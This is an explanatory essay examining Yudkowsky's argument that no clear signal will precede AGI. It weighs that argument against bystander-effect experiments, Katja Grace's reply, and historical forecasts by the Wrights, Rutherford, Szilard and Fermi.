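# The no-fire-alarm argument for acting before AGI is near

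## What does the no-fire-alarm argument say?

The no-fire-alarm argument concerns when people should begin preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI, made it in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He predicted that there would never be a clear, socially accepted signal that AGI was close. In his view, anyone who waits for such a signal before working on AGI's dangers will therefore start too late or never.

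Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. By its own account, MIRI began with the aim of speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute moved most of its research to it. The field now calls this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In 2017 MIRI was still mainly a research group working on mathematical foundations. It now expects AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and it calls for a halt to AI development.

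An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within twenty. Timelines differ partly because people define AGI differently, which also makes it hard for them to agree that it is near. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), for example, meant autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world", which is a much more demanding standard than a program that can do office work.

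### The view Yudkowsky opposed

In the years before the essay, many AI researchers placed AGI far in the future. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni asked about an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is a higher bar than AGI, so some respondents may have expected AGI sooner.

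Some who thought AGI was far away concluded that there was nothing to be done yet. Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, said in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might become pressing in hundreds of years, but it was so distant that he did not know how to work on it productively. Lynch (2017) reported him making the Mars comparison again at Stanford, seven months before Yudkowsky's essay.

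The US government took a milder line. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council published a report on the future of AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduced the main passages. The council's technology committee expected general AI to be at least decades away and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", partly because the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the worries were justified. It also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities. In an interview that MIRI quoted alongside the report, President Obama thought there was some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it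 out".

Obama's remark comes closest to Yudkowsky's target, because it assumes that we will see AGI coming. Brooks, writing a few weeks before the essay, objected on different grounds. He thought AGI was much further off than many pundits claimed, but he also denied that a machine clever enough to subvert human society could fail to understand the harm it was causing. An argument about signals doesn't address that objection. Yudkowsky takes the danger for granted in the essay and doesn't argue for it.

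### Alarm and smoke

Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" in a narrow sense, to mean a signal that lets people react to danger without embarrassment. He points out that an alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most bells ring when there is no fire. Yet people leave when they hear the bell and hesitate when they see smoke, as groups of students did in a well-known 1968 smoke experiment. His explanation is that the bell creates common knowledge: everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody who leaves will look silly.

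A fire alarm for AGI would therefore be a signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act on AGI risk and that doing so is not embarrassing. A breakthrough that alarms a few specialists does not qualify, and neither does one that alarms everybody in private if each person still wonders whether the others are alarmed. Smoke, by contrast, is evidence that AGI may be near, but that people can still reasonably dispute. Yudkowsky thinks smoke may well appear, but he denies that it will ever turn into an alarm.

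Yudkowsky's main reason is a selection effect. Until a machine performs a task, nobody knows how much intelligence the task requires, and the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Each success could therefore mean that AI has advanced further than people thought or that the task was easier than they thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky took the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of real progress in AI because its methods were more general. But he could not show that such a win comes ten years before AGI, which he said would require statistics from a thousand Earths. A sceptic can always reasonably argue that Go turned out to be easy.

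Yudkowsky also searched articles by leading researchers for what would convince them that AGI was imminent, and found three conditions. They would have to see how to build it with current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or encounter a machine that seemed smart in ways they still found magical. He argued that the first and third would be met only around the time AGI exists, and that the second might never be met, because laboratories pay their best people to work on whatever is still hard. He allowed that a rush of startling papers might one day make it respectable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away, but he expected other experts to protest even then that they still had no idea how to build it.

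### The premises and the three conclusions

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a run of stories, asides and provocations. Put as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. People hesitate to act on a shared danger while others dispute it, mainly because they fear looking foolish.
2. Every sign of AGI short of AGI itself will be open to reasonable dispute.
3. A disputed sign cannot make it common knowledge that action is due.
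4. Such signs also tell observers little about how many years remain.
5. Work that begins only when AGI has arrived, or is about to, comes too late to help much.
6. People can do useful work on alignment now.
7. Doing that work now is worth more than doing it later, or than spending the effort on something else.

He draws three conclusions from this material, and they need different amounts of it.

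**No accepted signal will come before AGI.** This conclusion depends only on premise 2, that signs stay arguable, and premise 3, that arguable signs do not produce common knowledge. It assumes nothing about when AGI will arrive or how hard alignment is, so someone who expects AGI in 2150 or expects it to be harmless could accept it.

Premise 3 is the weaker of the two because of a problem raised by Yudkowsky's own account of alarms. A fire alarm works without proving there is a fire, because people have agreed beforehand what to do when it rings and can walk out together even if they privately doubt that anything is burning. In principle, then, people could also agree on how to respond to a sign whose meaning is open to dispute. But Yudkowsky wrote that no one had described such a signal, argued convincingly for how much time it would leave, and named the projects that should start only then.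 He added that the next person to try would say something completely different. This was a fair challenge to those who wanted to wait, but it is weaker as a proof that no agreement is possible.

**A policy of waiting for an accepted signal fails.** This follows from the first conclusion and premise 5, that work begun at the end comes too late. Yudkowsky adds that even if he is wrong and an alarm does sound, alignment will no longer be a neglected problem by then, so a person who waited will have little left to contribute. This point concerns one person's contribution, and a world in which everyone started late might still solve the problem. His argument about the world as a whole relies on what he calls the law of continued failure. A society that ignores a danger thirty years away is making so many mistakes at once that an uncertain sign at five years will not correct them. His example is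 a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit numbers and will not learn from the next leak either. The law is a rule of thumb, and he offers no systematic evidence for it.

The second conclusion also applies to fewer people than it seems to. Suppose a donor decides to give once her own probability of AGI within ten years passes 20%, whatever anyone else thinks. She is waiting for evidence and doesn't need common knowledge. To argue against her waiting, Yudkowsky needs either premise 4 or premise 1, and he asserts both.

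If premise 4 is true, her estimate will barely change until it is too late, because after each breakthrough researchers still won't know how many more are needed for AGI. Yudkowsky expected people to know roughly as little as they did in 2017 "until very near the end".

If premise 1 is right, her threshold for acting hides her nervousness, and she will move it further away as she approaches it. Yudkowsky proposes a test for someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and who feels too uncertain to act. She imagines that everyone on Earth shares her estimate and agrees that a certain policy is the right response to it. If her unease disappears, the odds were not causing it. The test is clever, but it proves less than he wants. It keeps the probability fixed but adds universal agreement that the policy is a good one, which is a reasonable basis for feeling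 better about carrying it out.

**Work should start now.** This conclusion rests on premises 6 and 7, that useful work exists and that now is the time to do it. Neither premise is about alarms, and Yudkowsky gives them little space. He points in a parenthesis to three technical research agendas, one of which he co-wrote. He advises readers who find all three worthless to spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something better.

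He advises people who plan to work on alignment "later" to practice by spending a couple of hours every six months on the best alignment scheme they can devise, and to publish it, however bad. He had given similar advice to students who planned to donate once they had jobs, telling them to give about five dollars every three months in the meantime. He recalls that in MIRI's early years, people who planned to donate the next year were quite often still planning to a year later. Even a very weak version of premise 7 justifies exercises like these because they take so little time and money, but justifying a career or a national research budget would require a much stronger version.

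### Five supporting points

Yudkowsky gives five reasons against waiting, before he returns to smoke and alarms:

- If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.
- Inventors themselves have misjudged how close they were, as Wilbur Wright did with powered flight and Enrico Fermi with the nuclear chain reaction.
- The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, so an average researcher's sense of the difficulty is poor evidence about it.
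- Tools improve so fast that one graduate student can do in a week roughly what the whole field could barely do five years earlier, which makes today's toil a bad guide to the future.
- Confident statements that AGI is far off seldom come from any worked-out model of progress, as he inferred when a conference panel faltered over a question about the next two years.

The last four bear on premise 4, the claim that nobody can tell how much time is left. They support the claim about common knowledge, which gives the essay its title, only indirectly. People could agree on a trigger for action even if timing is hard to judge, and a few insiders could judge timing well without any such agreement existing.

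Yudkowsky uses the alien example to make a separate point. He credits it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. An early version appeared in The Independent in 2014, in an article by Russell with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether we would reply that it should call when it gets here and that we will leave the lights on. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who thinks it too early to prepare should be able to produce a schedule showing which tasks begin when, and that a person without one is merely procrastinating.

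The spaceship example shows that "decades away" alone does not justify "do nothing". It also does not depend on AGI being near. Russell was among those who told Etzioni "more than 25 years", and in a later book he gave a timeline of about eighty years, which Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. But the aliens in the example are certain to come, on a known date, in a ship that anyone with a telescope can see. Ng could accept the example and reply that he sees no comparable evidence that AGI is coming.

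### What Yudkowsky did not claim

The essay does not predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky says he does not mean that AGI is known to be imminent, and he allows that another slump in the field might lengthen timelines. He thinks people can rarely predict the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead. That counts against a confident forecast of five years as much as one of fifty, and he writes that most talk of AGI being near isn't based on a model either. He suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions were those who said at every stage that the invention could be a day or decades away.

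MIRI records that in 2017 its leadership grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, gave a loose range. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. These judgements about AI progress are separate from the no-fire-alarm argument and can't be derived from the absence of an alarm.

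Yudkowsky did not claim to know when AGI would arrive, but he was nearly certain that no clear signal would show it was near: "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." These views are compatible, but together they don't make a case for urgency. If nobody can tell whether AGI is three years away or forty, people who start work today may be just in time, or may spend decades on methods that later researchers throw out. The argument may therefore only rule out one excuse for delay, without giving people grounds for urgency.

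## Do groups really wait for permission to respond to danger?

Yudkowsky's claim that people hold back from responding to a disputed danger because they fear looking foolish rests mainly on one experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room, then piped what looked like smoke through a vent. Some students were alone, some were in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged, and the rest were each with two actors whom the psychologists had told to ignore it.

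Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, typically within two minutes of noticing it. Ten percent of those who sat with actors reported it. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups of three ordinary students (38%). Only one of those 24 students did so in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

The 38% reporting rate for groups of three ordinary students is more surprising than the 10% rate for students sitting with two calm people. A student might reasonably suppose that the two calm people know something, but none of the three ordinary students has special knowledge, and a group of three should produce a report more often than one person. If each had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting, at least one would have reported in 1 − 0.25³ of the groups, or about 98%. The actual rate is what we would expect if being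 in a group had cut each student's chance of reporting to about 15%. Eight groups is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, but even 75% is far below 98%.

Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke all told Latané and Darley they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog, added to simulate a city, and two students in different groups suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. But the results show that the others had a large effect on them, so their accounts of their reasons are not very reliable.

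### Later experiments and real emergencies

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, a general pattern that psychologists call the bystander effect. In 1981 Latané and a colleague reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that the effect had "withstood the tests of time and replication" (quoted in *Bystander Effect*, 2019). The smoke experiment itself has less support. Dominic Abrams, a psychologist who reran it on film, told Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, that people always reacted more slowly when they had company, including in groups of three ordinary participants. But he was speaking from memory, and his team never wrote up the work.

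*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, and in certain dangerous emergencies the presence of others did not reduce helping at all. The team attributes this to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors doing nothing, and when they were not strangers.

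Some later writers overstate this finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, an analysis of video from that killing, cites the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues reported that danger weakens the effect but only sometimes removes it.

Laboratories cannot stage serious violence, so *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) used security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from animated disagreements to serious assaults. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, whether by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%. Everyone except the two people in conflict counted as a bystander,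 so some of the helpers were probably friends.

This is compatible with the bystander effect. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so the victim usually got help even though most people did nothing. The finding does conflict with Yudkowsky's earlier post about the smoke experiment, *Bystander Apathy*, which described larger groups as less likely to act even collectively. That was true in the smoke-filled room, but on these streets larger groups were collectively more likely to act.

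The difference between one person's chance of acting and the group's also matters for AGI. One bystander can break up a fight, and one student can report smoke. If AGI is dangerous, one worried researcher can start working on the problem but can't make other people's systems safe, so it still matters whether everyone else is reluctant to act.

A street fight is also much less ambiguous than smoke. In a second study of camera footage, which the researchers summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene once the people in conflict showed aggression. More severe aggression made no further difference. People seem to act when they can tell that there is any danger. Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to stay debatable. If he is right, AGI is more like the smoke, where the presence of others does the most to discourage people from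 speaking up.

### Embarrassment, doubt or someone else's job

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky attributed the students' inaction to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person privately has doubts but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. He also argued that people who hesitate over smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really afraid of looking foolish. If doubt held them back, he reasoned, they would hesitate even more at a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.

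Yudkowsky combines two different explanations, pluralistic ignorance and hidden embarrassment. In pluralistic ignorance, other people's calm changes what a person believes, whereas an embarrassed person may still believe there is a fire but not want to be the one who says so. Latané and Darley leaned towards a change in belief. The students' descriptions of the smoke as steam or smog fit that explanation, but embarrassed students could also have said this as an excuse.

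Another experiment from the same year is harder to explain by embarrassment. Darley and Latané let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure in another room. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that four more people could too. The students could not observe how anyone else responded, and nobody was watching them. Those who thought they were the only listener were still much more likely to help, and on average they took less than a third as long to react. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person can assume somebody else is already dealing with the problem.

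Yudkowsky had listed diffusion of responsibility as a main cause in *Bystander Apathy*, but he left it out of his 2017 account of the smoke experiment. The omission matters because diffusion of responsibility needs a different remedy. Someone who assumes that experts are handling AI safety needs to find out that they aren't, and learning that it is now respectable to worry would not tell her that.

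Distress may be another cause. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) proposed that the presence of others heightens a bystander's distress, which triggers a reflex to freeze or avoid the situation. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, about 1,550 people judged an imagined scene of domestic abuse. Those who imagined other witnesses rated it as slightly less severe and held bystanders slightly less responsible. Each difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers, and there was no significant change in whether people said they would help the victim or call the police. This is weak evidence because the scene was imagined, but it slightly supports both changed beliefs and diffusion of responsibility as explanations.

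Yudkowsky designed a test to expose when embarrassment is making a person hesitate. She imagines that everyone shares her estimate of the odds and agrees on how to respond. Imagining this removes the risk of ridicule, but it also removes experts' disagreement with her, which was a legitimate reason for doubt.

A cleaner test would leave everyone's opinions as they are and ask whether a person would act if nobody could ever find out. A donor who is nervous about funding alignment research can try this by giving anonymously. The seizure experiment came close to this test. Its participants had no audience, but they were still less likely to help when they thought others were listening too.

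Yudkowsky proposed the test only for people who hesitate, but it should also work in the other direction. Someone whose friends and colleagues all expect AGI soon could imagine that they all thought it was a century away, and consider how much urgency she would still feel. Social pressure can cause alarm or calm that is unfounded, and nothing in the smoke experiment suggests that people who already worry about AI are immune to it.

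### Grace's reply

Grace tentatively accepts that people act less cautiously when others might judge them for being afraid, an idea she calls the "fear shame" hypothesis. She takes no position on whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She objects that alarms of the kind Yudkowsky describes hardly exist, and that people usually escape danger without them, even from fires.

People often ignore alarms. In Abrams's filmed rerun, an alarm was also ringing, and people who sat with actors stayed in the room anyway. In another filmed experiment that Grace describes, people who heard a fire alarm waited until a person in a vest told them what to do, then moved quickly. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could see the smoke and hear the alarms. Grace is unsure how far social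 pressure explains those deaths. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that a bell made them even more doubtful than smoke did, and that they normally stayed where they were.

Grace also asks what a fire alarm could make common knowledge. It can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. It is unlikely to be a particular probability of fire, because hardly anyone knows what probability an alarm implies. Yudkowsky thinks the alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is not embarrassing. But people know that others sometimes stay put and scoff, so nobody can be certain it won't happen this time, and common knowledge requires certainty. Yudkowsky could reply that an alarm only has to make leaving much less embarrassing. That is sensible, but it makes alarms a matter of degree, which is what Grace is arguing.

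Grace suggests several other ways alarms work. Her best guess is that they mostly alert people who have not noticed the fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided that everyone must leave, and anyone who stays will have to argue with it. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that schools drill children to respond. The noise is also painful, so even people who feel no fear have a reason to go outside.

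An alarm also provides impersonal evidence. Someone who gets up because a detector went off can point to the detector instead of relying on her own judgement that she smells smoke. Such evidence can help even if it doesn't reach everyone at once. In 2021, Grace gave the example that asking whether someone had seen GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was easier than saying that AI seemed scary.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

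Grace describes a gradual escalation that happens without an alarm. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke. Somebody gets up to look, somebody else remembers the dry grass in the next room, and people keep exchanging impressions until the group is worried or reassured. Embarrassment slows this down. People raise their worries as jokes so they can drop them if nobody responds.

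In two of her own experiences, talking about a possible danger led to an answer with someone close to her but not with a group of colleagues. At about three one morning, her boyfriend asked whether she could smell smoke. She had already checked the house and found people on Twitter who could smell it too, so she told him it was probably something large burning far away. Another time, she and some colleagues heard an extremely loud bang in a foreign city. Her colleagues joked about it and changed the subject before the group had learned what it was, while she kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone.

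Groups may also be right to stay calm. Someone in a group has more evidence than someone alone, including other people's reactions, and doing nothing may be reasonable if all of it is inconclusive. Grace points out that these experiments never put anyone in real danger. The students who stayed in the room were mistaken only if the smoke should have convinced them they were in danger. People on their own may be too jumpy in general, but that is hard to believe of the smoke experiment, where reporting the smoke took only a short walk and ignoring a real fire could have been fatal.

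Grace came to doubt that fear is what people are ashamed of. She felt embarrassed during the pandemic when she wore a heavy-duty respirator among people who weren't wearing one. But she expected to feel much the same about wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation, or walking out on a group to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. Those things would all make her stand out without making her look frightened. A friend also told her that going without a mask among people who wore them felt just as hard.

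She concludes that the pressure against showing fear is only somewhat stronger than the pressure to show it. Once a worry has followers, they win each other's approval by voicing it. The smoke-filled room therefore resembles the early stage of a public concern, when somebody has to be the first to voice it.

### Ozone, recombinant DNA, climate and covid

Grace lists dangers that people took seriously even though, as far as she knew, no single event had made it acceptable to worry. Based on a quick look at Wikipedia, she says that the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for the theory of ozone depletion in 1976, and that several countries then banned CFCs, the chemicals responsible. A smaller group had already been worried enough to investigate. As she understands the history of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, a few scientists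 became concerned about particular experiments. Their concern spread and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

Her other cases are less clear. People have described both Californian wildfires and Greta Thunberg's words as fire alarms for climate change, but she knows of no single event that settled the matter. During covid, average concern rose and fell in waves, and people judged one another for being too cautious as well as for not being cautious enough.

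These cases show that people can act on a disputed danger, but not that they act in time. Covid killed millions of people despite the caution. Ozone is the most encouraging example, but governments didn't agree to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol until 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That hole may have been closer to a fire alarm than anything Grace mentions.

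A defender of Yudkowsky can also accept that natural alarms are rare and treat this as bad news. People have to build whatever creates common knowledge of a danger, and for most dangers nobody has made the effort. The defender might cite covid, the Chernobyl accident, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and continuing climate change as results.

This is a fair reply to anyone who finds Grace's cases reassuring. But it relies on examples of failure, and people remember disasters better than dangers that somebody averted early. It also doesn't show that a lack of common knowledge caused these failures. Engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before, and managers overruled them. By the spring of 2020, practically everyone knew that everyone else knew about covid, and governments still disagreed about what to do.

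### A bias towards calm

Psychological research supports a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's. People are less likely to respond to danger when others are present, especially when the danger is ambiguous, so public discussion of an ambiguous danger probably tends towards calm. There is no good evidence that groups fail to respond until someone gives them permission. Embarrassment is one likely cause of the effect among several, and nobody has measured how much of it embarrassment explains.

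A research field also differs greatly from a waiting room. The students had only a few minutes to react, whereas AI researchers often know one another and can argue for years, which should make the effect weaker. But a researcher who raises the alarm too early may damage her career, while a student who mistook steam for smoke and reported it risked only a moment's awkwardness.

Grace advises people to ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their current associates and, if so, to adjust their level of concern. She also suggests naming in advance what would make them act. A donor who plans to act once her odds reach 20% could write that number down, and would then notice if she changed it.

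Grace rejects the inference from "there will never be an alarm" to "act now". She observes that no event ever made it suddenly respectable to believe the world is round, but the lack of such an event was no reason to believe it before the evidence came in. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is remote has reason to check for bias, but may still think it remote afterwards.

If groups respond to danger slowly rather than not at all, how much time they have matters a lot. Grace, who is more worried about AI than most people, suspects that by the time everyone agrees to act, it will be too late. Whether she is right depends on how long before AGI the disputed signs appear.

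## Have major inventions arrived without clear warning?

Nobody can yet observe how long before AGI its disputed signs appear, so Yudkowsky looked to earlier inventions. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* he wrote that important technologies "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. He cited Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". All three stories have a basis in fact but show different things.

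### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The story comes from Wilbur Wright himself. According to Aviation Quotations, he told the Aéro Club de France in November 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. He was accepting a gold medal and joking at his own expense, seven years after the remark. Accounts also differ on how long he expected flight to take. In one quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur recalled predicting that flight would "not be within our lifetime", and Orville later remembered him saying a thousand years.

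Wilbur made the remark after a summer of disappointing tests. The brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they suspected the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Octave Chanute, an older engineer who watched the tests, assured them that nobody had ever got better results, but Wilbur still "considered our experiments a failure". That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and worked out better figures. In 1902 they flew a glider they could control, and by the end of that year they were planning a powered machine.

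Wilbur was badly wrong in August 1901, but he had about a year's notice of his success. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people can rarely time a big development more than a year or two ahead. Wilbur's 1901 prediction is weaker evidence about considered forecasts, since he seems to have been expressing disappointment.

Outsiders made worse predictions. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes an editorial, published 69 days before the Wrights flew, that predicted a flying machine would take one million to ten million years to develop. Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft had just fallen into the Potomac. Such a serious and expensive attempt was what Yudkowsky calls smoke, a sign that flight might be near, but the newspaper took its failure as proof that flight was far off.

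### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Yudkowsky compares him to modern AI researchers who find their work so laborious that they resent talk of easy breakthroughs. But in the longer passage in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford gave a physical argument about experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. He said, correctly for that method, that these could sometimes release more energy than the proton supplied but would not yield energy on average.

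Rutherford was wrong when he went beyond his technical qualification. His biographer quotes him as believing that we were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale. Newspapers also dropped the qualification. Two days after his speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

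The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect, hoping to delay a dreadful weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Such a motive is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public statements were useless as a forecast even though he foresaw the possibility. That is a reason to doubt that leading experts will raise the alarm about a danger they foresee.

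### Szilard saw it coming, then gave up

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled thinking about the speech as he crossed Southampton Row. It occurred to him that an element which gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

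Szilard saw the possibility of nuclear weapons more than a decade before Hiroshima, but he didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, or when anyone would find it. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because a published mass for helium was wrong. He wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements, which would have included uranium. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 needed for the tests but failed.

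After another candidate, indium, failed too, Szilard gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Sixteen days later, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. Szilard had thought about the chain reaction longer than anyone, and he lost faith in it just before the discovery he needed was published. His case is better evidence that the last years before a breakthrough can feel like any others than Wilbur's joke is.

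### Fermi's 10%

Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure appears in Szilard's account of a conversation early that year. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might lead to bombs and that they should keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons, which would allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

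This is one man's memory, about two decades later, of an argument he took part in. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Nobody had yet measured whether uranium released neutrons when it split, and Fermi later recalled that slightly different numbers could have made a chain reaction impossible. Szilard did have a reason for a higher estimate. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus were too heavy for their electric charge, so he expected them to shed neutrons.

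Fermi also changed his mind quickly. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi detected them in his own experiment as well. That month he told Navy officials that uranium might produce a controllable reaction or an explosive one, as Henry Smyth recorded in *Chapter II. Statement Of The Problem* of the US government's history of the bomb project. Within months Fermi and Szilard had become too optimistic, believing that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, told them it would not.

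Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi put net power from fission fifty years away, but he admits he has lost the citation. Smyth's history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, quotes a memo of August 1940 in which George Pegram, the head of Fermi's department, was more open-minded. Pegram considered the chain reaction "not definitely proven" but even further from being disproven.

Rabi objected to what Fermi did with the number. In Szilard's telling, both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The episode is mainly a failure to act on a fair probability, though only a partial one, because Fermi started the experiments at once. He resisted secrecy, however. He agreed to delay publication when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, but insisted on publishing after a French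 team did, and Pegram decided to publish.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a later retelling on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, skips from the street crossing in 1933 to the conversation in 1939. It omits that Szilard spent the years between backing the wrong elements and then gave up. It also describes Fermi as losing the argument over publication, but by Szilard's account Fermi won it in 1939. American physicists began to withhold such results in 1940.

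Rabi's point is a better argument for urgency than the claim that nobody can see inventions coming, because it requires only a probability that people can debate and an outcome bad enough to justify precautions.

### What the leading project knows

Yudkowsky's peak-knowledge argument is that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know. An average researcher, further from the work, may not realise what she is missing, so she could say a breakthrough is decades away while another group is nearly finished. His example is Fermi's reactor, which was running in a Chicago squash court in December 1942 while other physicists, he supposes, still thought a reactor was fifty years off.

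The wartime records support him on the gap between insiders and outsiders, but they also suggest that he underrates the insiders' forecasts. Compton's 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* gave an optimistic estimate of three to five years to separate enough uranium for bombs. The first atomic bombs exploded four years later. However, the government spent billions of dollars on the project, which made the estimate easier to meet.

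The argument doesn't explain Wilbur Wright's mistake, because in 1901 he probably knew more about flight than anyone else alive. Outsiders can also notice more than Yudkowsky allows. Smyth wrote that public statements in 1939 and 1940 had led people to associate U-235, the form of uranium that fissions most easily, with great things to come. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov later inferred from the absence of fission papers in American journals that the Americans were working on a bomb.

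Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning, agreed that AGI would have no fire alarm but thought Yudkowsky gave too much weight to hidden knowledge. She replied that seeing no sign of AGI is still weak evidence against it, even though secret work could always be far ahead of published work. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. She would not expect this pattern if laboratories were hiding major advances, unless they were unusually strategic about what they published.

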